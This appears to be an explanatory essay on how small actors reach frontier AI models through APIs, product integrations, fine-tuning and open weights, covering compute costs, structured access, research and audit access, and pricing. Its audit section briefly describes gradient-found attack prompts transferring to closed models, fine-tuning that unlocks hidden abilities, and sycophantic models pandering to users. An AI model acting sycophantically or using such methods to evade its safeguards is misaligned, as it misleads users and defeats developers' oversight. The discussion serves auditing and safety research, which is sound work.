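# Access to frontier AI models through APIs, product integrations and fine-tuning

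## What hosted access is and why it matters to those with little compute

Hosted access means using an AI model that stays on the servers of its developer or of a cloud provider the developer has authorised. The customer sends requests and receives answers, but not the model itself. ChatGPT works this way, and so do many products whose makers have never trained a model.

A *model* here is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers, its *weights*. Developers train a model by running it on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. This takes a great deal of processing power, or *compute*. OpenAI said that it built GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, with more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Running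 a finished model to answer a question, known as *inference*, takes comparatively little compute each time, and the developer can spread the cost of training over all its users.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers publish their models' weights for download, which makes those models *open-weight*. With hosted access, the developer lets people use the model but keeps the weights.

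Keeper Tax, an app for freelancers and contractors, combines the main forms of hosted access. Its software sends requests to OpenAI's GPT-3 through an *API*, or application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another and receive the results. Providers usually charge by the *token*, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. The freelancers who use the app to find tax write-offs have a *product integration*, which lets them benefit from GPT-3 without an OpenAI account. Keeper Tax also used *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples. It added about 500 examples a week, and accuracy rose from 85% to 93%, according to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021). These figures deserve some caution because OpenAI was promoting its own product. The custom version ran on OpenAI's servers, as the original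 did.

### Why a small budget means a long wait

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple formal account of who can build what, and when. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware prices determine how many operations that money buys, b = f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs, p = f_a(b). Putting the second function around the first gives

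p = f_c(i), where f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i)).

They call f_c *compute investment efficiency*. Performance in this equation is directly measurable, for example as a language model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Capabilities are what a model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and may appear suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so f_c rises over time. This produces an *access effect*, where a fixed level of performance costs less to reach each year, and a *performance effect*, where a fixed budget buys more performance each year. On a graph of performance against investment, the curve moves left and up. "Access" in this framework means being able to afford to train the model, not renting it through an API.

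The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen sharply. Pilz and colleagues cite image classification, where training a model to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also cite GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of cloud compute to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

To see who gains from this, they consider when three groups would reach a hypothetical "Capability X", which appears once a model performs well enough. *Large compute investors* spend heavily to advance the frontier and reach X first. *Secondary actors*, such as companies that invest significantly in training without trying to lead, reach it after efficiency improves further. *Compute-limited actors* (individuals, academics, small collaborative projects) reach it last. By then the large investors have moved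 well beyond X, because the same efficiency gains let them get more from their own budgets. Capabilities therefore spread while the leaders stay ahead, except on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left almost no room for anyone to stay ahead.

All of this assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues state these simplifying assumptions in a footnote and relax them later.

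Dropping the first two assumptions makes things worse for small actors. Leading developers have raised their spending much faster than anyone else (GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, against GPT-3's $4.6 million), and they publish less and less about their methods. Dropping the third assumption makes things better for small actors. Pilz and colleagues note that APIs and product integrations give actors with little compute advanced capabilities they could not otherwise reach, and that some APIs also let users partly retrain a custom version of the model. The developer still controls the interaction, and can charge for it and apply safeguards.

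### A worked example

Suppose a frontier training run costs $500 million and a small actor has $1 million. The actor needs the cost of that performance to fall by a factor of 500. If costs fall by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

t = ln(500) / ln(g).

With a threefold fall each year this comes to about 5.7 years, and with a sixfold fall about 3.5. The budget matters less than one might expect, because it enters through a logarithm:

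| Small actor's budget | Wait if costs fall threefold a year | Wait if costs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 7.8 years | 4.8 years |
| $1 million | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| $10 million | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |

Ten times the money saves about two years at the slower rate and a little over one at the faster.

These numbers are illustrative, and $500 million is not an estimate for any real model. The slower rate resembles the history that Pilz and colleagues collected. A drop from $1,000 to $5 over four years is about 3.8-fold a year, and Mosaic's tenfold saving over two years is about 3.2-fold a year. A sixfold annual fall would be faster than either. Both cases are several years old, one concerns images and the other is a company's claim about itself, so they don't establish today's rate for frontier language models.

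The frontier also advances during the wait. After 5.7 years, the small actor has a model that matches one already 5.7 years old. If the leader's training budget doubles every two years, the growth rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for large investors, the frontier run of year four costs $2 billion, and the small actor must wait about 6.9 years to match it at the threefold rate. The small actor's lag therefore grows, even though the models it can afford improve.

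The true wait may be even longer, because the formula counts only compute, and Pilz and colleagues stress that a large training run is also a hard engineering problem that needs skilled researchers. Someone willing to download a model instead of training one can get comparable weights far sooner, since the best open-weight models trail the frontier by months. A Mozilla estimate from September 2026 put the gap at three to six months, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it may now be nine.

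Hosted access lets people use a model with almost no wait, if the developer will serve them. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship it released in November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). At those prices, a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token response costs 12 cents. The $1 million that was far too little for training would pay for more than eight million such requests.

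Pilz and colleagues write no equation for hosted access, but a natural one would separate the performance an actor can own from the performance it can use. The actor can still own f_c(i), but it can use the larger of f_c(i) and h, where h is the performance of the best model that a developer will rent to it. For most small actors, h is much larger than f_c(i). But the developer sets h and can lower it to zero, which would return the actor to f_c(i) and the years in the table.

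### Shevlane's case for keeping the model at home

A developer might host its model simply to charge for it. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues for hosting on safety grounds. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers offer controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system instead of handing the system over. He calls this *structured access*, and his main example is GPT-3.

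A developer can train a model to avoid harmful tasks, but if the developer publishes the weights, a user can train the harmful ability back in. Restrictions on use therefore do little by themselves, and Shevlane says developers need two kinds of controls.

*Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as output filters, and others are procedural. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool. Vetting is far less crude and leaves other customers with a model that knows some medicine. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building their own copy of it.

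Both kinds are possible in principle for software that runs on a user's own machine. Shevlane reviews methods such as a network so sensitive that any change to its weights ruins its performance, and encrypted weights that work properly only with a secret key. He considers this "an uphill struggle". The user has the file and as much time as they like to work on it. When the model runs on the developer's servers, users have no local copy to tamper with. The developer can monitor what customers do, cut off those who break the rules, and tighten the rules when a use turns out to be harmful.

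Shevlane argues that a model is both information, a file that people can read and copy, and a tool that people can put to work, and that withholding some of the information is a poor way to control the tool. Because the chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive outputs, Microsoft researchers released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use it without restriction, and the rest couldn't use it at all. A developer also can't recall published information or stop recipients from passing it on. A developer that hosts a model can allow only certain uses and can cancel access later.

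Shevlane's paper is mostly argument, written when GPT-3 was nearly the only large example of hosted access. Parts of it depend on the developer noticing misuse and stopping customers from training a rival model on the outputs they buy, a threat Shevlane raises himself.

He spends the most space on the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in whom they serve. Part of his answer is that "democratization" has two meanings. It can mean that many people can use a technology, or that its users collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. Publishing the weights achieves the first but makes the second harder, because nobody can then enforce a common decision. He also doubts that wide availability helps the weak in particular. For example, when handcuffs become common, the police benefit because they have the legal authority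 to make arrests.

This seems right, but it works better as a warning against expecting too much of open release than as a defence of leaving the decisions to companies. Shevlane more or less concedes this, writing that the only way to distribute the developer's power is to place structured access within a wider framework of governance, with rules from governments or independent bodies. Hosting a model does not by itself create that framework.

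Shevlane sees a more immediate benefit for academics. University researchers lack industry's compute and have been falling behind in building large models, but they can study hosted ones. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter summary of his proposal, he mentions work on GPT-3's truthfulness and biases that used only the API. He would also like developers to let approved researchers analyze a model's internals without receiving the weights.

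### From the GPT-3 API to 2026

OpenAI opened its API, which ran GPT-3 models, on 11 June 2020. OpenAI (2020) described the interface as "text in, text out". A developer sent a prompt, which could include a few examples of the task, and got a continuation. The API began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

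OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for research, misuse would be easier to respond to, and the models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have benefited from a free download. The third reason bears directly on small organisations, since a small firm with a copy of GPT-3's weights in 2020 might have been unable to use them.

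Product integration soon followed, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020 for use in Microsoft's products and services (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that by March 2021 more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers were using the API, and the models were producing 4.5 billion words a day. It also said many of those developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering.

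OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live, and developers had to join a waitlist until November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) removed it in supported countries and credited better safeguards for the change. A month later it opened fine-tuning to all API customers. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that the model behind the 2023 ChatGPT API cost a tenth as much as the previous best GPT-3 model. OpenAI added fine-tuning for that model the same year, and its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* reported early tests in which a fine-tuned version matched GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. Pilz and colleagues were referring to this kind of fine-tuning when they wrote that some APIs let users partly retrain a model.

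Access had been widening, but the record for 2026 is more mixed. New flagship models still reach outside developers quickly. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with subscribers and API developers due to follow within days, and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in the API on the day of its release. But in May OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, according to a notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their custom models will run for as long as OpenAI keeps the underlying base models.

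In June, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them because a Trump administration directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and expected broader availability within weeks.

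### Whether renting counts as diffusion

People disagree about how to describe what hosted access does in cases like these. On one view, a capability spreads when more people can use it. The freelancer who finds a tax write-off benefits even if someone else owns the weights, and counting only the people who can *train* such a model would miss nearly everyone who benefits. Pilz and colleagues seem to lean toward this view when they list APIs among the "alternative means of diffusion".

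The opposing view is that a capability has not really spread if one company or one government can take it back. Foreign customers of Fable 5, for example, lost access to a frontier model after a few days. Work by Pilz and colleagues also lends some support to this view. They write that publishing a model's parameters causes "immediate, irreversible diffusion", and they recommend structured access as the cautious alternative. That recommendation makes little sense unless hosting a model spreads its capabilities less than publishing it does.

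Part of this dispute is about terminology, and it becomes easier to resolve by specifying whether only the ability to use a model has spread, or also the ability to adapt, reproduce or keep it. The choice of definition still has consequences for policy. Pilz and colleagues place great weight on the period between when a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability and when it reaches malicious actors, because that is the time society has to prepare. The period may end on launch day if rented use counts as reaching them, but if the developer's safeguards hold, it may last until others can train or download an equivalent model.

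The remaining questions are empirical: which small actors developers admit in practice, how much those actors can do with the models they rent, and, most importantly, what happens to them when access ends. A firm that can move to a comparable model within a week has lost little by not owning the first one, but a firm with no comparable model available may have to wait years to regain the capability it was renting.

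## Choosing between queries, product integration and deeper access

A developer that keeps its model's weights private still has to decide what people may do with the model. It can let them send queries, let other companies build the model into their products, or let outsiders examine and alter some of the model's internals. Most small customers only send queries, through an API or an app.

### What happens to one request

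Suppose a two-person accountancy firm writes a program that sends a scanned lease to OpenAI's API and asks for the payment dates. The program first identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters tied to the firm's account. OpenAI can tell from the key which customer is asking, but not which person, because everyone who uses the program shares the same key. At this point, OpenAI can refuse the request, limit how many requests the account sends, or block the account from using certain models.

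The developer then checks the input. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and it keeps a flagged image for manual review even when it has agreed to store nothing else. A developer can also run *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, to detect other forbidden uses. The developer decides what the classifiers look for and how suspicious a request must be before they block it.

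The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a step called inference. The firm controls the prompt and usually a few settings, such as how much randomness to use in choosing each token. The developer controls the rest, including which version of the weights the model's name refers to and whether to add its own standing instructions. The developer could also record any intermediate number in the computation. OpenAI keeps some of them, encrypted, for up to 24 hours so that its servers needn't process a repeated prompt from scratch.

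Output checks work like input checks, except that the developer can also cut an answer short or replace it. The firm sees only the final result, so it may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

OpenAI then keeps abuse-monitoring logs, by default for up to 30 days, which can contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' outputs. It doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in. Billing requires little more than a token count and an account to charge. A model developer can therefore notice a sudden jump in a customer's traffic without keeping the customer's prompts.

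Some customers don't want copies of their clients' records on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI offers approved customers *zero data retention*, which means it discards prompts and responses after processing them. Discarding them weakens Shevlane's case for hosting, which relies on the developer noticing misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that the company's existing checks for these customers judged each interaction separately, although some serious misuse is visible only across many interactions.

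OpenAI's answer is a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI says automated software compares related interactions while the content stays on the customer's own storage or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. It says its staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the text. However, OpenAI can, on written notice, make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then read the content that classifiers flag.

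### When the model sits inside someone else's product

A product integration puts another company between the user and the model. Usually, the user types something into an app, and the app's server adds the product company's instructions and any documents the task needs, then sends everything to the model's developer under the product company's API key. The product company pays the developer and decides how to recover the money from its users. Both companies can see the content, and each has its own rules about keeping it.

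The product company is responsible to the developer for misuse because the developer's contract is with that company. OpenAI explicitly requires customers whose content it doesn't log to make sure their own users follow its policies. Such terms divide responsibility between the two companies but don't decide what either owes to people harmed by the misuse. If the developer can't identify the offender, it may have to act against the whole product, which would also affect honest users.

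Apple's voice assistant, Siri, offers a ChatGPT extension to people who may never have dealt with OpenAI. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the extension is off until the user enables it. Apple then sends ChatGPT the user's requests and any attachments they choose, along with their time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address but supplies a general location to help OpenAI prevent fraud and comply with the law.

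A user without a ChatGPT account pays OpenAI nothing. OpenAI may use the request only to answer it, not to train on it, and must not store it unless the law requires it. If the user signs in, OpenAI's ordinary policies apply, so it may log the conversation and train on it. Subscribers who sign in also get the features of their paid plan. Apple applies similar terms to people who use ChatGPT without an account in Xcode, its tool for writing apps, according to Apple's *Intelligence in Xcode & Privacy*.

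These terms protect privacy well, but they give OpenAI very little information for recognising repeat offenders. OpenAI can still refuse a harmful request, and its *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* says that it processes these conversations to provide a "safe response". But it can't easily ban someone whose account and address it never receives. Users report problems to Apple and choose separately whether to share the details with OpenAI.

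The extension is still available in iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's software. Users of the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, must explicitly ask for ChatGPT before Siri sends anything to it, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*.

Siri AI itself depends on another company's work in a different way. Google (2026) and Apple jointly announced a multi-year collaboration to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models. The most capable of Apple's models, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. But Apple doesn't simply send queries to Gemini. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to their customers" (Miller, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* adds that Apple keeps complete control of the software on those servers, and that its devices trust only software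 it has cryptographically approved.

Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with roughly 1.2 trillion *parameters*, or weights. *Apple's AI Reboot*, a newsletter from aicentral, says neither company has confirmed this. It also describes the model as Google's, while Apple describes it as its own. Whichever description is more accurate, a customer of Apple's size can negotiate for control that the accountancy firm can't.

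### Four ways to get at a model

Open-weight models widen the choice because the company that runs a model and rents it out (the *host*) does not have to be the company that trained it.

| Arrangement | Up-front cost | What the user can change | What the user can inspect | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model by API | Little or none | Prompts and some settings; sometimes a fine-tuned version | Inputs and outputs; sometimes token probabilities | The developer, or a cloud provider that sells access |
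| Closed model inside a product | None, or a subscription | Whatever the product's settings allow | The answers on the screen | The product company or the developer |
| Open-weight model rented from a host | Little on shared machines; more for dedicated ones | Prompts and settings; the weights too, if the host allows it | Outputs from the host, plus the published weights | The host, though the user can look for another |
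| Open-weight model on one's own machines | The price of the machines | Everything, within the licence | Weights and all internal computation, but not unpublished training data | In practice, only the user |

The user of a product depends on both the company that makes it and the company that supplies the model, and either can withdraw the service. Someone who rents an open-weight model depends on a host, but that dependence is much weaker when several hosts offer the same weights. However, a host can save money by storing the weights at lower precision, which may change the answers, and a customer who sees only outputs may not notice.

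The last row looks best to anyone who cares about control. Its problem is the machines.

### The memory that free weights need

To run quickly, a model's weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to the processors. If a model has N parameters and each takes b bytes, the memory it needs is roughly

memory = N × b × (1 + w),

where w allows for the working data that builds up as the model reads and writes. Dividing by the memory on one chip and rounding up gives the number of chips.

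This example uses a model with one trillion parameters, an allowance of 20%, and chips that hold 80 gigabytes and cost $30,000 each. The allowance and the price are illustrative assumptions.

| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | With the allowance | Chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | 30 | $900,000 |
| 1 byte | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | 15 | $450,000 |
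| Half a byte | 500 GB | 600 GB | 8 | $240,000 |

The small actor with $1 million in the earlier example could afford the option in the middle row, but the chips alone would take almost half its money. It would still need servers, networking, electricity and someone who can keep the system running. A typical academic group or small firm has far less than $1 million.

Many large models use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. This saves a lot of computation but not much memory, because the next token may need a different part. An owner can also keep some weights in slower, cheaper memory, but the model then answers much more slowly.

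Owning chips is even less economical when they sit idle. Spread over three years, $450,000 of chips costs about $411 a day. If the accountancy firm sends 200 requests a day, it pays about $2 per request before electricity and wages, compared with 12 cents for the GPT-6.2 Astra request priced in the previous section. The firm would need to send more than 3,400 requests a day to bring its chip cost per request below 12 cents, and a rented open-weight model may well be cheaper than Astra.

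A host gets that volume by pooling customers. So people with little compute often use a large open-weight model through an API too, and their requests pass through much the same stages as before. But they can change hosts, and nobody can withdraw the weights from every host at once. Many smaller open-weight models fit on a single chip or a good laptop, so people can run them without a host.

### What researchers need beyond answers

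An accountancy firm can do its work with queries alone, but a researcher who wants to know why a model gives an answer often can't. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) examines the minimum access that different kinds of safety research require and sorts the possible forms of access into five categories.

- **Sampling** means sending prompts and collecting the outputs automatically. Fuller versions show the probability of each possible next token, or let the researcher change the method of choosing among them.
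- **Fine-tuning** ranges from training on examples to training against a researcher's own measure of success, or with rewards.
- **Inspecting** means reading the model's internals. These include its weights, its *activations* (the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input) and *gradients*, which show how a small change to each weight would affect some measure of performance.
- **Modifying** means changing the internals, for example setting one part to zero to see what stops working.
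- **Meta** access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, snapshots from earlier in training, facts about its design, and families of models that differ only in size or in fine-tuning.

Researchers can modify a model's internals without inspecting them. For example, they can learn something by switching off part of a network without seeing the numbers in it. This suggests that a developer could permit some experiments on internals without disclosing the internals themselves.

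Bucknall and Trager then examined 66 safety papers, drawn from the publications of five AI organisations since 2020 and papers that cited them. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied only models to which the researchers had internal access. Of the 18 academic papers, one did, while ten used open-source models and five used an API. Five of the 15 papers on evaluating models relied on an API alone, but none of the 19 on alignment (making models behave as their users want) or the 25 on interpretability (studying how models work inside) did.

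This sample leans toward company insiders because of how Bucknall and Trager assembled it. It also can't show the projects that researchers abandoned, so they interviewed 12 AI researchers about those. Seven, all academics, said that lack of access often decided whether a project went ahead. One had given up entire projects at an academic lab. Seven interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One said that the models their group could easily run were useless for some of this work, and that the best downloadable ones were borderline even on rented hardware.

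Eight interviewees complained about missing information. A researcher who observes odd behaviour through an API may not know whether it comes from the training data or the training method. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular kind of fine-tuning and learned after publication that the developer hadn't used it on that model.

Several of the researchers interviewed thought they could still do plenty of useful evaluation through an ordinary API, with only prompts and outputs, if they could afford enough tokens for statistically sound results. Interpretability research needed nearly every kind of access, but in 2023 most of it used small models anyway, so closed weights weren't yet its main obstacle.

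Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a *research API* with five additions to the commercial service:

- more information about each model
- token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning, with an account of how it works
- families of related models

They leave out direct access to internals, which they consider too sensitive for the benefits that 2023 methods could offer. Of the five items, they would give the more sensitive ones only to researchers who have earned more trust, perhaps after a review by a board independent of the company's own research. A developer could supply much of this modest list without new technology.

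### Whether an auditor can work through an API

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls for considerably more access for audits, in which an outsider checks a system for risks and other people rely on the verdict. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box* access lets the auditor examine the weights, activations and gradients and fine-tune the model, and *grey-box* access falls in between. The paper also calls for *outside-the-box* access to the documents, data, code and internal test results behind the system.

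Querying a model can reveal harmful answers but can't prove that it will never give one, because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With access to gradients, an auditor can search for inputs that cause harmful answers far more efficiently than by guessing. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using such methods on open models and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a developer has trained the model to hide, sometimes with only a few examples.

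Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of examining a model's internals with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who worries that a model panders to conservatives or liberals can test many conversations and find no pandering. They argue that it would be stronger evidence if a classifier given the model's internal activations couldn't tell the two kinds of user apart, because a model can't adapt to a user's politics if its activations don't represent them. A weak classifier could miss information that the model does use, though, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect.

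*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats *black-box* testing as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that such testing works for any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and measures the behaviour that users will encounter. These are good reasons to guarantee every auditor black-box access, but they don't address Casper and colleagues' objection about rare or hidden failures, which matter most when the danger is severe.

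Developers have mostly replied that deeper access would leak secrets. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size, design and training details. Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

The worry about leaks is better founded. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even token probabilities can reveal part of a model's architecture. They add that a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and that evaluators who work for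 several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may never have done it before.

Casper and colleagues think developers can manage these risks without letting the weights leave their servers. An API could run an auditor's analysis on the model and return the results, which they call *de facto white-box* access. Auditors could write their tests on a mock model first and then submit them to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they could visit a secure room at the company, as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They would sign confidentiality agreements like those that bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues also observe that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

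I find this persuasive for contracts and secure rooms, which other industries already use, but less so for APIs. Casper and colleagues themselves say that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure API is an open research problem. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still described the privacy-preserving tools as too inefficient and burdensome for reliable use at scale.

### Research access in 2025 and 2026

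Charnock and colleagues report that in recent evaluations some outside evaluators had longer to test models and could read the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before answering. But access remained inconsistent, and evaluators often had only days for testing when they wanted weeks. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes outside access as often limited to a black-box API and dependent on the developer's discretion, with access to internals "highly limited".

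The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't say what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step change. They suggest that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This shows that companies value the limited assessments they now allow, but it is only weak evidence that they would welcome deeper ones.

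All of this applies to evaluators whom a developer has chosen to admit, often before a model's release. An academic without such an arrangement usually has the same commercial API as the accountancy firm, and OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning, one of the few deeper forms of access it has offered. To experiment on activations or gradients, the academic still needs an open-weight model, either a small one on the department's own machines or a large one on rented machines that give access to the model's internals.

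## Setting prices and sharing out capacity

A small customer usually pays whatever the developer's price page lists. Most of the bill depends on how many tokens the customer sends, how many the model writes, and how many of the sent tokens the developer's servers processed recently and can reuse from a *cache*, or temporary store. OpenAI adds these up as

charge = (input × p_in + cached input × p_cached + output × p_out) / 1,000,000,

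where each p is a price per million tokens. Output usually costs several times as much as input, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes only one at a time. Output also includes tokens the customer may never see. Google, for example, charges the output price for the "thinking" a model does before it answers.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Suppose a task uses 50,000 input tokens, about the length of a short book, and 5,000 output tokens. The input costs 20 cents and the output 10 cents, so the task costs 30 cents.

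| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the task | Tasks for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.60 | 16,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.30 | 33,300 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.15 | 66,700 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until the end of 2026 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $0.056 | 178,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0075 | 1.3 million |

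Customers pay less if they cache input that they reuse, or if they can wait for results. If the accountancy firm from the previous section asks many questions about the same 40,000-token file, it can pay Anthropic 1.25 times the input price to store the file for five minutes. With Opus 5.5, the firm then pays a twentieth of the input price for those tokens in each later request that reuses them, so the 30-cent task costs about 15 cents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also halve their prices for *batch* work, which the customer submits in bulk and collects later. Anthropic lets customers combine the two discounts, which would cut the cost of the task to about 7 cents.

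Other charges are easy to miss. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and Anthropic estimates that a research paper in PDF form comes to about 125,000. Reading one paper therefore costs about 6 cents with Haiku, rather than 1.25 cents at the headline price, and 50 cents with Opus. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also charge $10 per thousand web searches, plus the tokens in the search results.

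### How a 30-cent task pays for a training run

A developer spends the money for training before it has any customers, then recovers it a little at a time. If training costs F and the model performs N paid tasks in its lifetime, the price of a task has to cover roughly

price = s + F/N + m,

where s is the cost of serving the task and m is everything else, including profit. With the illustrative $500 million training run from the first section and 2.5 billion tasks, F/N is 20 cents. With only 100 million tasks it is $5, so a developer with few customers couldn't offer a 30-cent task without losing money.

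Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how the price of a task is divided in practice. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that 66 cents of each dollar remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If a task were priced at 30 cents, about 4 cents would cover serving, 6 cents would cover fees and marketing, and 20 cents would go toward training, research and other costs. These figures are averages over all of Anthropic's business, so they are only a rough guide to a single API request.

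On these figures, a customer who spends $10,000 on Opus contributes less than $7,000 to costs that run into billions. Pay-per-use moves the risk of an unpopular model from the customer to the developer and its investors. The customer can stop at any time, but much of Anthropic's infrastructure spending is fixed while its revenue depends on use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company lists this mismatch among its risks.

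### When renting a server is cheaper

A customer with enough work might spend less by renting a server and running an open-weight model on it. At an assumed $20 an hour, a server costs about $14,600 a month. At 30 cents a task, the customer would break even at roughly 49,000 tasks a month, or 67 an hour, day and night. The accountancy firm's 200 requests a day come to only about 6,000 a month.

To reach 67 tasks an hour, the server must process about 1,000 tokens a second, most of them input. If the work arrives only during office hours, the server sits idle for most of the month and must run about four times as fast when it is busy. Renting it only for those hours lowers the bill, but the break-even rate is still 67 tasks for every hour the customer pays for.

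The server also can't run Opus, so it makes more sense to compare it with the cheapest hosted model that does the job as well as the open-weight one. If that is Sonnet 5.5, the break-even point doubles to 97,000 tasks a month, as it does if the customer can use Opus in batches. If Haiku 5.5 is good enough, the break-even point rises to nearly two million, or 44 tasks a minute, which may be more than the server can handle. The calculation also leaves out the wages of whoever looks after the server. For most small organisations, the better reasons to rent one are privacy, control over the weights and protection against losing access.

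### Who gets served when there isn't enough

Developers don't always have enough chips for everyone who wants to pay. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's filing describes an environment in which "customer demand exceeds available compute". Drawing on reports of a leaked version of the filing, RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) adds that Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor.

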